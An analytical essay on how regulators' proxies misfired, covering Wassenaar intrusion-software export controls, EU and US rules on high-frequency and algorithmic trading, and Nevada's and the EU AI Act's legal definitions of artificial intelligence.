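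Controlling the tools rather than the intrusion software itself also helped less than the drafters had hoped. Researchers build programs that automatically write exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is dangerous and should be fixed first. The exploit could be exported freely, but the program that "generates" it would need a licence.

The 2014 analysis reads the definition as broadly as possible. Software that diverts a program is covered only if it is also specially designed to escape monitoring or defeat a countermeasure, and much debugging and patching software arguably is not. The argument is much stronger for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own network, because their tools have to do everything the definition lists, as a real attacker's would.

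Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that sends out data without the informed permission of the data's creator or of the computer's user or administrator. Spies and hired testers use the same techniques, but only the testers have permission, so this definition is a better proxy for surveillance. Judging by the cookie rule, though, governments would probably have argued for years about when permission is informed.

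Hardly anyone disputed the definition's purpose. In early 2014, experts who took part in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy site, that they wanted to curb the trade in commercial surveillance systems and did not mean to control exploits that researchers use legitimately, but the negotiators were mistaken about what their wording covered.

### The draft rule of 2015

The United States normally puts changes to the Wassenaar list into force without asking for public comment, because the notice-and-comment requirement does not apply to rules on foreign affairs. The Commerce Department relies on technical advisory committees of industry volunteers to spot problems before it agrees to a proposal, but they had not objected to this one. At a U.S. House hearing in January 2016, Cheri McGuire of the security company Symantec offered as an explanation that, to her company's knowledge,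 no cybersecurity firm sat on the committees, and that the text they saw differed from the text Wassenaar members adopted.

When Commerce officials began drafting the American rule, they grew worried that the control on technology reached much further than they had understood. In May 2015 they published the rule as a proposal and invited comments for 60 days. In the notice in the Federal Register (2015), they asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research, and admitted that its impact was "unknown to BIS", the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the department's export rules.

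The draft would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Its controls covered penetration testing products and "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities. Officials would have refused a licence by default for anything that supported rootkits, which conceal an intruder's control of a machine, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws that nobody has yet fixed. They could also have demanded an applicant's source code. The draft removed exemptions that had applied to many of these products, including the one for mass-market software. According to Hinck, these changes went further than the Wassenaar text, so some of what companies disliked came from the draft rather than the international definition.

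The department received 264 comments, according to the House Oversight Committee, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Some argued that the definition was technically flawed because it covered tools that remove malware or patch systems. Others objected to the number of licences that security testers would need for work their clients had authorised. A third group worried about research, because someone who finds a flaw usually has to explain to the software's maker, often a stranger in another country, exactly how an attacker could exploit it. Many commenters supported the rule's aim and suggested exceptions or narrower definitions, while others thought that no rule based on the Wassenaar text could avoid serious harm.

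Companies raised the same objections at the hearing and gave examples. Symantec needed fewer than a dozen export licences and expected that number to rise to at least 1,000, each taking about six months to prepare. Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware described a flaw reported by a researcher in Poland whose employer was in the Netherlands. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the fix were in India. The company would have needed several licences to share the information, including some for American staff to talk to foreign colleagues in the same office.

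Symantec had a commercial reason to estimate high. VMware's example is better evidence because it describes work that had been done, and an official could follow it step by step and see which steps would need a licence. The head of the American delegation to Wassenaar told the hearing that many of the comments were "right on the mark". Van Diepen (2016), a senior State Department official, conceded in his written statement that the draft had "missed the mark".

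The companies also had support from more than 100 members of Congress, who had written to the president's national security adviser, and from the Department of Homeland Security, which wanted the government to re-examine the rule. But it probably mattered more that the Commerce Department already had doubts and asked for comments before the rule took effect. Unlike the State Department with its 1992 encryption limits, it heard the objections in time to drop its draft. The United States, as a Wassenaar member, could then ask the other members to reopen the control list.

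### Two rounds of renegotiation

The government first considered whether it could solve the problem alone. The new entries were in the least sensitive part of the Wassenaar list, so each member had a lot of freedom in applying them. Mulholland told the committees that a purely American solution would not work. More than half of the flaws reported to VMware in 2015 came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries, and most of them could still have needed licences from their own governments.

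On 1 March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States had proposed deleting the control on technology for developing intrusion software. All 41 members had to approve the deletion, as Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* noted, and 31 had already put the 2013 text into effect. At the January hearing Van Diepen had predicted that those members would say they had applied the control for more than a year without problems and ask why the United States was having any.

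The December 2016 plenary rejected the American proposal. Federal Times' *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools* (2016) reports one concession, a clarification that the entry on tools was aimed at code used to command and control malware, not at ordinary defensive products. The control on technology did not change.

The American delegation had meanwhile added outside experts, among them Mulholland and Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company. They attended the technical meetings from June 2016 until the plenary of December 2017, which agreed to most of what researchers had asked for. Hinck lists the changes, including the wording on command and control that Federal Times dates to the year before:

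| Subject | 2013 text | After December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Software specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software | Software specially designed for its "command and control" |
| Updates | No exception | Exempt if the system's owner or operator authorises them |
| Technology | Licence needed | Exempt for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response |
| "Standard execution path" | Part of the definition | Still part of the definition |

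The members therefore left the misconception in the text and exempted the activities it harmed most. Hinck pointed out that security tools used for other purposes might still fall under the definition. The exemption for updates adopted the permission test that Bratus and colleagues had recommended. The correction came almost three and a half years after their first analysis in July 2014, and most of that delay came after the American government had accepted that there was a problem.

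The United States then took nearly four more years to write its own rule. In October 2021 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule with a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows exports to most destinations without a licence. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), by the law firm DLA Piper, warned that the exception depended so heavily on the facts of each deal that it would help with only a narrow subset of them. The department took comments again, postponed the start from January to March 2022, and issued the final version that May. According to Mayer Brown (2022), commenters had found the term "government end user" unclear, so the final rule added a list of examples.

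The long revision delayed the controls. The United States agreed in 2013 to control surveillance tools but did not do so under these entries until 2022, although its encryption rules already covered many of the same products.

### Countries that had not asked

According to Wolf, no other government held a public consultation on the 2013 text. The EU added intrusion software to its export list in 2015. The State Department pointed out that most members had applied the control "without apparent controversy", which is the best argument that the Americans worried too much. A licensing office that knows a rule's purpose can read broad wording narrowly, and much export control works that way.

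But a government that doesn't ask for objections will hear fewer of them. Mulholland thought the other countries had seen little harm because their security industries were small, a view that suited an American company. Still, Symantec was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do, and McGuire complained that governments interpreted the same words very differently. RCE Security, a researcher's blog, described a student who could not publish his full dissertation because he was unsure what the definitions covered. These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have counted how much research people abandoned.

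Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but automatically adopts its controls. In early 2016 it tried to define intrusion software more rigorously, but a few months later it greatly reduced its licence requirements instead.

### Whether the controls reached their targets

An export control only requires a seller to ask permission, so a government that wants a sale can approve it however well the definition fits the product. The clearest evidence is the case of Hacking Team, one of the companies the 2013 entry was written for. After intruders stole and published the company's emails, Microsoft lawyer Cristin Flynn Goodwin told the House hearing that the emails showed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan, and that the Italian government had licensed the software under the Wassenaar control. Microsoft wanted the control rewritten, and some of the sales may have taken place before the EU adopted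 the entry. Even so, the definition covered Hacking Team's product, and the company still got its licence.

By early 2018 there had been further reports of European companies selling surveillance software to dictators in the Middle East, and the EU was revising its export law to give more weight to human rights.

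## Algorithmic trading: expert reviews and detailed rules

Governments learned what was wrong with their definition of intrusion software only after they had agreed on it, but European lawmakers were warned earlier about a problem with their planned rules for computerised trading. In 2012 a group of economists told them that their proposed ban on cancelling orders within half a second would probably make markets worse. The European Parliament voted for the ban anyway, but the final law left it out.

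### Order books and cancelled orders

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of the prices at which people are currently willing to trade. Suppose the most anyone will pay for a share is €10.00 and the least anyone will sell it for is €10.02. The two-cent gap is the spread. Someone who wants to buy immediately pays €10.02 to whoever was waiting to sell at that price. The number of shares on offer near the best prices is the market's depth. In a thin book, one with little depth, a large order uses up the best offers and continues at worse ones, so the price moves.

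Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the spread between the two prices. They lose money when the price moves before they can react. If news makes the share worth €10.06, a market maker still offering 1,000 shares at €10.02 loses €40 to whoever buys them first. Market makers therefore constantly cancel and replace their orders.

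In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the details of an order. High-frequency trading is its fastest form. High-frequency firms usually trade with their own money, often keep their computers in the exchange's own data centre, and send large numbers of orders within thousandths or millionths of a second. Which firm's order arrives first depends on latency, the delay between an event and the order's arrival at the exchange. According to the Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012), the final report of Britain's Foresight review, high-frequency firms accounted for perhaps 30 per cent of share trading in the United Kingdom and over 60 per cent in the United States.

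Some traders cancel orders to deceive others. A spoofer places large sell orders without intending to complete them, waits for others to conclude that the price is about to fall, buys from them at a lower price and cancels the sell orders. In quote stuffing, a trader floods the exchange with orders and cancellations to slow down rivals. A single cancelled order looks the same in the book whether it came from a spoofer or a market maker.

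### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered its losses, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their joint findings to 30 September 2010.

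According to the investigators, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, at 2.32 pm. Its program aimed for its sales to equal 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and then sold them, largely to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 2.45 pm an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, although some shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes.

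The fund's program had used trading volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers. The investigators warned, in lessons reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), that high volume is "not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity".

Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues examined records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. In the version published in 2017, they found that these accounts did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed. In an earlier version, they had concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded. These conclusions are compatible because a firm that never holds contracts for long will sell in a falling market just as it does on a quiet day.

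In 2015 American prosecutors alleged another cause when they charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing the E-mini market. On the day of the crash, his program had kept four to six very large sell orders just above the best price, at times making up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the book. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. His orders may well have pushed the price down that afternoon, but he had used the same method on many other days without a crash, and he switched the program off shortly before the steepest fall.

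These accounts suggest different remedies. If the fund's program started the crash, brokers need price limits on such programs, and exchanges need automatic halts. If spoofing contributed, regulators need better surveillance. Only Sarao's case involves cancelled orders, and a rule that orders must last at least half a second would hardly have hindered him. Prosecutors counted about 19,000 changes to his orders in under two and a half hours, or about one change every two seconds to each of the five orders he had in the book.

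### The half-second rule

The crash prompted politicians in Europe and the United States to draft rules based on three technical assumptions. European lawmakers assumed that traders who cancel orders quickly are probably doing harm, and that markets would be calmer if orders had to stay in the order book. American regulators assumed that they could understand how a trading program would behave if they had its source code.

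The European Commission proposed a new version of MiFID, the EU's main law on financial markets, in October 2011. It wanted firms that trade by algorithm to describe their strategies to regulators every year, but it did not propose a minimum life for orders. Markus Ferber, the centre-right German member who led the European Parliament's work on the law, proposed in Parliament's *Draft Report* (2012), published in March, that every order be valid for at least 500 milliseconds. He wrote in the explanatory statement that the aim was to slow down trading, but he gave no reason for choosing 500 milliseconds. He also wanted exchanges to charge more for cancelled orders than for completed ones.

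Before any vote on MiFID II, the economists Maureen O'Hara, Oliver Linton and Jean-Pierre Zigrand warned that market makers would suffer losses if they could not cancel outdated orders. The British government released their Foresight working paper on 31 August 2012 and summarised it in the press release *Foresight research on computer trading assesses proposed MiFID II policy measures*. Less than four weeks later, the European Parliament's economic committee approved the law with the 500-millisecond rule by 45 votes to none (Flanagan 2012, *What's In and What's Out in MiFID II*).

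The full Parliament debated the law on 25 October, two days after the final Foresight report appeared. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) summarises the speeches. Robert Goebbels, a Luxembourg Social Democrat, said that speed did not imply liquidity and that curbs would penalise "short-term profit hunters". Werner Langen, a German Christian Democrat, wanted speed limits to stop powerful computers from manipulating the market. His colleague Thomas Mann called 500 milliseconds the right level. Michel Barnier, the commissioner responsible, opposed an outright ban on high-frequency trading and reminded members that the 2010 crash had "not yet been fully understood".

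The next day, members approved their amendments by 495 votes to 15 (European Parliament, *Markets in financial instruments. Recast*, 2012). Under the rule, nobody could cancel or modify an order for half a second (Finextra, *European Parliament votes in favour of tougher rules to curb HFT*).

Some people involved doubted that the rule would last. Johannes Spanbroek, speaking for the trading firms' association FIA EPTA, said in Markets Media's *HFT may actually be the winners from MiFID II's 500 millisecond ruling* that it was a "bargaining chip" for Ferber's talks with national governments. Kay Swinburne, a British Conservative MEP, called it "unlikely" to remain, according to WatersTechnology's *MEP Says No to Minimum Resting Times*. Both opposed the rule, so their predictions may have been partly wishful. FIA EPTA was still campaigning against it a year later, and its *MiFID Position Paper*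 (2013) describes the rule as "unworkable".

### The Foresight review

Foresight is a British government programme that assembles scientific advice. For this review, it drew on about 150 academics and other experts from more than 20 countries over two years, and on more than 50 commissioned, peer-reviewed papers. It also consulted about 350 people in the industry and elsewhere. For each policy under discussion, the reviewers set out the purpose, likely benefits, costs and evidence.

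Their case against a minimum life for orders uses an idea that Thomas Copeland and Dan Galai published in 1983. A waiting order is a free option for everyone else, because others can accept the price if it becomes favourable to them and ignore it if it does not. The option is worth more the longer it lasts and the more volatile prices are. A market maker who must leave an order in place for half a second will therefore demand a wider spread or offer fewer shares, especially in turbulent markets, when depth is most needed. Aggressive high-frequency firms would gain, because they could trade against outdated orders that their owners were not allowed to cancel. One commissioned paper put the cost of these trades at up to €1.33 billion a year in Europe. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes market makers would not adjust their prices.

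The reviewers had little direct evidence on minimum order lifetimes. The currency-trading platform EBS had required orders to last at least 250 milliseconds since 2009, and its owner credited the rule with preventing a flash crash, but no one had studied its effects. The results of a commissioned simulation weighed against such a rule. Even so, the academics who submitted studies all doubted the idea. Their argument is convincing because each step follows from a market maker's incentives, and it refutes the premise that longer-lived orders would calm a fast-moving market.

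Some members of Parliament mainly wanted to make short-term speculation less profitable and may have been willing to accept a wider spread, so the dispute was partly about policy. But if the economists were right, the rule would also have failed to achieve that aim, because it would have rewarded the most aggressive fast traders.

The Foresight verdicts on the main European proposals, and what became of them in the directive that the EU adopted in May 2014, were as follows:

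| Measure | Foresight, 2012 | Directive, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trading halts | Supported, with coordination between exchanges in a crisis | Exchanges must be able to halt trading after a large price move |
| Minimum price steps | Supported, if similar markets adopt a common policy | Exchanges must adopt them |
| Duty on market makers to keep quoting | Little support, except for voluntary schemes that reward them | Algorithmic market makers must agree with the exchange to quote for part of the day |
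| Limits on the number of orders per trade | A blunt instrument that calls for caution | Exchanges must be able to set limits, and may charge more for cancelled orders |
| Describing algorithms to regulators | Too vague and too expensive | Firms must report that they use algorithms, and describe their strategies if asked |
| Minimum life for orders | Likely to reduce depth | Not included |

The reviewers also rejected a proposal to replace continuous trading with periodic auctions, which would remove most of the advantage of speed. They thought it "unrealistic and draconian" as a general rule. They advised regulators not to change the rebates that exchanges pay traders for posting orders that wait to be filled, and found too little European evidence to say how much to restrict off-exchange trading.

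Their support for automatic halts had a weaker basis than the summary suggests. In the detailed chapter, they conceded that the research was mixed, with many studies finding harmful effects, and that most of it predated high-speed trading. The best evidence was a single case, the five-second halt that ended the E-mini's fall in 2010.

It is hard to determine how much the review influenced the final text. The Commission had never proposed a minimum life, and the trading industry lobbied against it. The British Treasury sponsored the project, according to *Future of computer trading* (2012). Britain was also negotiating the law, and London had a great deal of business to lose. Some critics distrusted the review for similar reasons. The brokerage Themis Trading (2012) complained that it missed the main issues, including exchanges that profit from the fast traders they are supposed to police.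 The review's chair, Clara Furse, had run the London Stock Exchange until 2009. None of this undermines the argument about outdated orders, which anyone can check independently.

### Two messages a second

The directive set three conditions for classifying a firm as a high-frequency trader. The firm must use equipment designed to reduce latency, such as a computer in the exchange's data centre, and its system must decide on individual orders without human intervention. It must also have a "high message intraday rate", where a message is an order, a quote or a cancellation. The directive left the threshold for this rate to a delegated act.

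The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which advises the Commission, put forward three tests in 2014:

- an average number of messages per second in any one financial instrument, such as a share
- that number, or a higher average across everything the firm trades on one exchange
- a comparison of how long the firm's cancelled or modified orders had lasted with how long those of other traders had

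The comparison would have adjusted automatically as markets sped up. But a firm could not have known its own status without data on its rivals, and some firms would always have counted as high-frequency, however slow the market. In 2016 the Commission chose the combined test, with thresholds of two messages a second in one instrument or four across an exchange. Better Regulation's *Article 19 High frequency algorithmic trading technique* gives the British version of the first threshold. Only messages about instruments with a liquid market count, and in general only those a firm sends when it trades with its own money. Exchanges give firms monthly estimates of their message rates on request.

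Consider an exchange that is open for eight and a half hours, or 30,600 seconds. The thresholds are then 61,200 messages a day in one share, or 122,400 on the whole exchange. Suppose two firms both meet the conditions on equipment and automation:

- Firm A sends 62,000 messages a day in one share, or 2.03 a second, and counts as a high-frequency trader.
- Firm B sends 60,000 a day in each of two shares. That is 1.96 a second in each and 3.92 in total, so it does not count.

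If Firm B starts trading a third share and sends only 3,000 messages a day in it, its total rises to 4.02 messages a second and its status changes. It then needs a licence even if it trades only its own money, and it must keep time-stamped records of all its orders, including cancelled ones.

The average is a rough proxy for speed. A program that sends 1,000 messages a second for one minute and then stops for the day sends 60,000 messages, which is below both thresholds. The other two conditions do not measure bursts either. A firm that sends messages at a steady, moderate pace may count even if it causes no trouble. But any firm can calculate an average in advance, and a regulator can check it.

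Estimates of the industry's size also depend on the measure used. ESMA's economists studied 100 European shares in May 2013 and found that high-frequency traders accounted for 24 per cent of the value traded when firms were classified by their main business, and 43 per cent when they were classified by how long their orders lasted.

Ferber welcomed the Commission's decision but warned that "if the calibration goes wrong, the regime will be undermined", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU defines high frequency trading*. A wrong number was at least easier to correct in a delegated act than in the directive. The EU later gave the Commission a similar power over its threshold for AI models.

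### Limits on orders per trade

The directive made exchanges responsible for limiting the ratio of orders to completed trades. In 2012, the Foresight reviewers looked for published academic studies of such limits and found none. Several countries soon provided test cases.

On 2 April 2012 the Italian stock exchange began to charge traders who sent too many orders for each trade they completed. A study commissioned for Foresight compared trading before and after the charge. Its preliminary finding was that spreads widened and depth fell, especially in large companies' shares. The Government Office for Science reported this with a warning about the method. High-frequency firms are usually most active in large companies' shares, so the finding fits the view that the charge drove away market makers. But Italy was in the middle of the euro crisis, and a before-and-after comparison can confuse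 the effects of the crisis with those of the charge.

In the same month, Canada's share-trading regulator began recovering its costs by charging firms according to the number of messages they sent. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that firms that sent many messages cut back sharply. The total number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by about 30 per cent, and the average spread rose by 9 per cent. The Canadian charge is a better test than the Italian one because it affected some firms much more than others for reasons unrelated to market conditions.

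The Oslo exchange introduced a fee in September 2012 for traders who sent more than 70 orders per trade. The exchange did not count orders that stayed in the book for more than a second, or quick changes that improved an order's price or size. Kjell Jørgensen, Johannes Skjeltorp and Bernt Arne Ødegaard found that traders sent fewer orders per trade after the fee, while spreads, depth and price swings hardly changed. They thought the results differed from those in Italy and Canada because the exemptions let market makers keep offering shares without paying the fee.

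A 2013 German law required high-frequency traders to hold a licence, algorithmic orders to carry a label and exchanges to charge for excessive use of their systems. Because the law introduced these requirements together with a limit on orders, it is difficult to attribute a change in German trading to the limit alone.

The Canadian result in particular contradicts the premise that fast cancellation is a sign of harm. If most of the cancelled orders had been harmful, trading should have become cheaper when their number fell. Oslo's rule also used cancellation as a proxy for harm, but it did little damage because it exempted the orders most likely to be useful. Its benefits may have been small too, since nobody showed that it prevented any manipulation.

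### Source code and Regulation AT

In the United States, the CFTC began in 2013 by asking the industry more than 120 questions about automated trading, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. Officials had in mind the 2010 crash and the broker Knight Capital, which lost $460 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 because of faulty software.

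In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Trading firms that used algorithms would have to register even if they held no customers' money. They would also have to keep their source code and hand it over on request, without a subpoena. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records that many of the first 54 comment letters were opposed, and that all 19 letters received after a public meeting in June 2016 expressed concern.

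The CFTC narrowed its plan in a revised proposal in November 2016. Officials would need a subpoena or an order approved by the commissioners before they could see a firm's code. The proposal also required a check on each order, by a firm, broker or exchange, at two stages instead of three. The 27 letters that followed still called the rules too detailed and too expensive.

Three years before the CFTC's proposal, the Foresight review described serious problems with the premise that code would let a regulator understand an algorithm's behaviour. Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, considered a European plan under which firms would describe their algorithms to regulators. A full description would need every program a firm had written, plus the code libraries and tools it used. Cliff estimated that the plan would cost about €1 billion a year if anyone read the material.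 Firms also update their algorithms so often that an annual review would miss many changes. Above all, much of the danger comes from how firms' algorithms react to one another, which a regulator can't see by reading any of them alone.

A regulator reading Knight Capital's new code would not have found the fault behind the firm's failure. According to the SEC, Knight's technicians had installed the code on seven of eight servers, and the eighth still ran an old program.

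Code is more useful after something has gone wrong than before. The Government Office for Science suggested making high-frequency firms keep their code for a time, with an explanation of its purpose, to help investigators prove abuse. The American dispute was therefore partly about who should control access to the code. Firms feared that their most valuable property would leak from a government database, and a subpoena let them object before handing it over.

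The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020 by three votes to two, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, criticised Regulation AT for assuming that automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading, pointing out that people also disrupt markets when they type in the wrong number. He also objected that the list of required controls would have been "frozen in time" in 2015.

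The replacement, which the CFTC adopted in December 2020, has three principles. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its measures are reasonable.

Different commissioners had written the 2015 proposal, and two of the five in 2020 voted to keep it, so this was not simply the correction of an error. The principles also assume that exchanges will police the firms that bring them business. Tarbert argued that exchanges have the incentive and the knowledge to do so. The large investors whose views the Foresight reviewers collected were less sure, because high-frequency firms are among the exchanges' most important customers.

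### The case for keeping the rules

Europe kept its detailed rules. Many of them are in regulatory technical standards, which ESMA drafts and the European Commission adopts as delegated acts. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to test their algorithms, set limits on the price and size of orders, and be able to cancel all their open orders at once. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to handle at least twice the highest number of messages per second they have recorded.

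ESMA reviewed this system in 2021 and found no fundamental problems. In 2024 the EU amended the directive to make exchanges more open about how and why they halt trading. ESMA then drafted a new version of the standard for exchanges, which RegAlert lists as proposed. Britain copied the EU rules, including the two-message test, when it left the union.

Supporters can point to 2 May 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order, and several share indices briefly fell. British regulators fined Citigroup nearly £62 million in 2024 because its controls should have stopped the whole order.

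A person made that mistake, which supports Tarbert's point that errors aren't unique to automated trading. The case also supports specific rules on order size, since limits prevented more than half of the damage the trader could have done and stricter ones would have prevented the rest. Such limits only require a firm to know how large an order it could ever want to place. They don't depend on a theory about why traders cancel orders or on a regulator's ability to predict what a program will do.

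## Legal definitions of artificial intelligence

Rules specific to artificial intelligence are harder to write than rules that apply whatever software is used, such as a limit on the size of an order, because lawmakers must first decide which software counts as artificial intelligence. Their definition is then a proxy for the dangers they have in mind, such as a car with nobody watching the road or a biased hiring program.

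### Nevada's driverless cars

In 2011 Nevada became the first American state to pass a law on driverless cars. In *NRS 482A.020* (2011), a section of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the legislature defined AI as the use of computers to enable a machine to "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". The law, as reprinted in Josh Blackman's *Nevada's Autonomous Car Law* (2012), defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself.

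This definition assumed that imitating a human driver sets a driverless car apart from an ordinary one. But cars already on sale did some of what drivers do. Adaptive cruise control slows a car when the one in front slows, and parking assistance steers it into a space. The legal scholar Ryan Calo raised the problem before the bill passed. In *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* (April 2011), he called the definition of autonomous vehicles "unclear, even circular" and doubted that its drafters wanted the state to test and certify the self-parking Lexus LS 460L.

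A self-parking car with satellite navigation, such as the Lexus, had everything on the statute's list, and it did drive itself while parking. A judge might still have excluded the Lexus by deciding that a car that only parks itself does not "drive itself". A car that navigated by cameras and stored maps instead of satellites would not have been covered at all.

Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles dealt with the problem first. Its *Agency Draft of Proposed Regulation R084-11* (October 2011) introduced the term "autonomous technology" for equipment that lets a vehicle drive without a person's active control and continuous monitoring. In the final version, *Adopted Regulation R084-11*, which took effect in March 2012, the department said it would interpret "autonomous vehicle" to exclude cars with parking assistance, adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and similar aids, unless the car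 could also carry out all the mechanical operations of driving unsupervised.

In 2013 the legislature put nearly the same list of exclusions into the statute (*NRS 482A.025*, 2014). An autonomous vehicle became a vehicle "equipped with autonomous technology" (*NRS 482A.030*, 2015). The new test is whether a person still has to control or watch the car, which is much closer to the purpose of a road safety law. The old definition of AI stayed in *Chapter 482A* (2013) for the time being, but the definition of an autonomous vehicle no longer depended on it. In 2017 the legislature replaced its own wording with the terms of J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels. The Nevada Revised Statutes (2024) cover vehicles at levels 3, 4 and 5.

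Nevada took about two years to remove a misconception from its statute, but its agency had made the error harmless within eleven months of Calo's objection. Few carmakers had much at stake in the old wording, and the agency was already writing detailed rules for the same vehicles.

### How researchers and policy documents define AI

Policy writing at the time and for years afterwards commonly compared machines with people. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) measured how far this differed from the way researchers think about AI. They sorted definitions using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. The scheme classifies definitions by whether they concern how a system thinks or how it behaves, and by whether they compare the system with people or with an ideal, such as reaching a specified goal as well as possible.

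"Defining AI in Policy versus Practice" reports two surveys of AI researchers from 2019, who were recruited mainly through mailing lists. In the first, 98 researchers saw pictures and descriptions of six technologies and rated how strongly they agreed that each used AI. Most agreed about Siri (93 per cent), automated licence-plate readers (80 per cent) and software that compares police booking photos (74 per cent). They were more divided on the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner (60 per cent), and none agreed about binoculars. Eighteen also wrote their own definitions, 72 per cent of which compared AI with ideal thinking or behaviour rather than with people. In the second survey, 86 researchers chose among four definitions, and 65 per cent preferred one based on ideal thinking or behaviour.

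Krafft and colleagues then examined 40 English-language documents on AI policy and ethics. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. In the others, 57 per cent of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. To check their own judgement, the team also counted how many definitions contained the word "human". It appeared in 28 per cent of the AI researchers' definitions and 62 per cent of those in the documents.

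None of the documents was a statute, and they came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments, so the study is weaker evidence about legislators than its title suggests. The sample of eighteen written definitions is also small, though the larger second survey points the same way. Krafft and colleagues worried that comparing AI to humans would turn lawmakers' attention to imaginary future machines and away from licence-plate readers. In Nevada the comparison had the opposite effect, because the legislature applied it to any human behaviour, however minor, and so covered ordinary cars.

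The paper recommended a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, had adopted in 2019. That definition described a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The EU first tried a different definition, then copied a later version of the OECD's.

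### The Commission's list of techniques

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In the European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021), an AI system was software that pursued human-defined objectives, produced outputs such as predictions or decisions, and used at least one technique from an annex. The European Commission listed three groups of techniques there:

- machine learning, in which a program learns from data
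- approaches that reason from encoded knowledge, such as expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists
- "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods"

The European Commission had foreseen that such a list would become outdated, so it asked for the power to update the list by delegated act. It explained in a recital that this would keep the list in step with the market and technology. Under the proposal, it could add techniques similar to those already listed.

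The last group of techniques covered much ordinary software, such as route planners, which search for the shortest path, and spreadsheets that use statistics to fit a trend line to sales figures. *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported concerns that the definition was too broad and might also leave loopholes for companies that wanted to avoid the rules. *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a post on the blog Minimize Regret, agreed that the list included everything and added, "and that's great!"

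There is a serious argument for defining AI broadly. Most duties in the proposal applied only to particular uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing who may have a loan. A program that unfairly rejects applicants does the same harm whether it uses a neural network or a simple formula. If the list of uses identifies the dangerous systems, a very wide definition of AI has little downside, whereas a narrow one would exempt simple programs from rules that should apply to them.

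Italy told the Council of the EU that limiting the AI Act's definition of AI to software could miss AI built into hardware. In comments collected in the Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Slovakia questioned the Commission's delegated powers, including its power over the list in that definition. In the European Parliament, the French member Jean-Paul Garraud proposed that changes to the list go through ordinary legislation, according to Parltrack's *183 Amendments of Jean-Paul GARRAUD related to 2021/0106(COD)*. There was a legal reason for caution, because the definition determines what the whole Act covers, and a delegated act may not touch the essential elements of a law, as the Commission had learned from Dyson's vacuum cleaner case.

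### From the list to "infers"

In December 2022, national governments agreed on their version, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which deleted the annex and the power to amend it. It required an AI system to operate with "elements of autonomy" and to infer how to reach its objectives using machine learning or approaches based on logic and knowledge. The Council said it wanted to separate AI more clearly from simpler software. The Commission would specify and update the techniques in both categories through implementing acts instead of delegated acts. It adopts implementing acts under the control of a committee of national officials.

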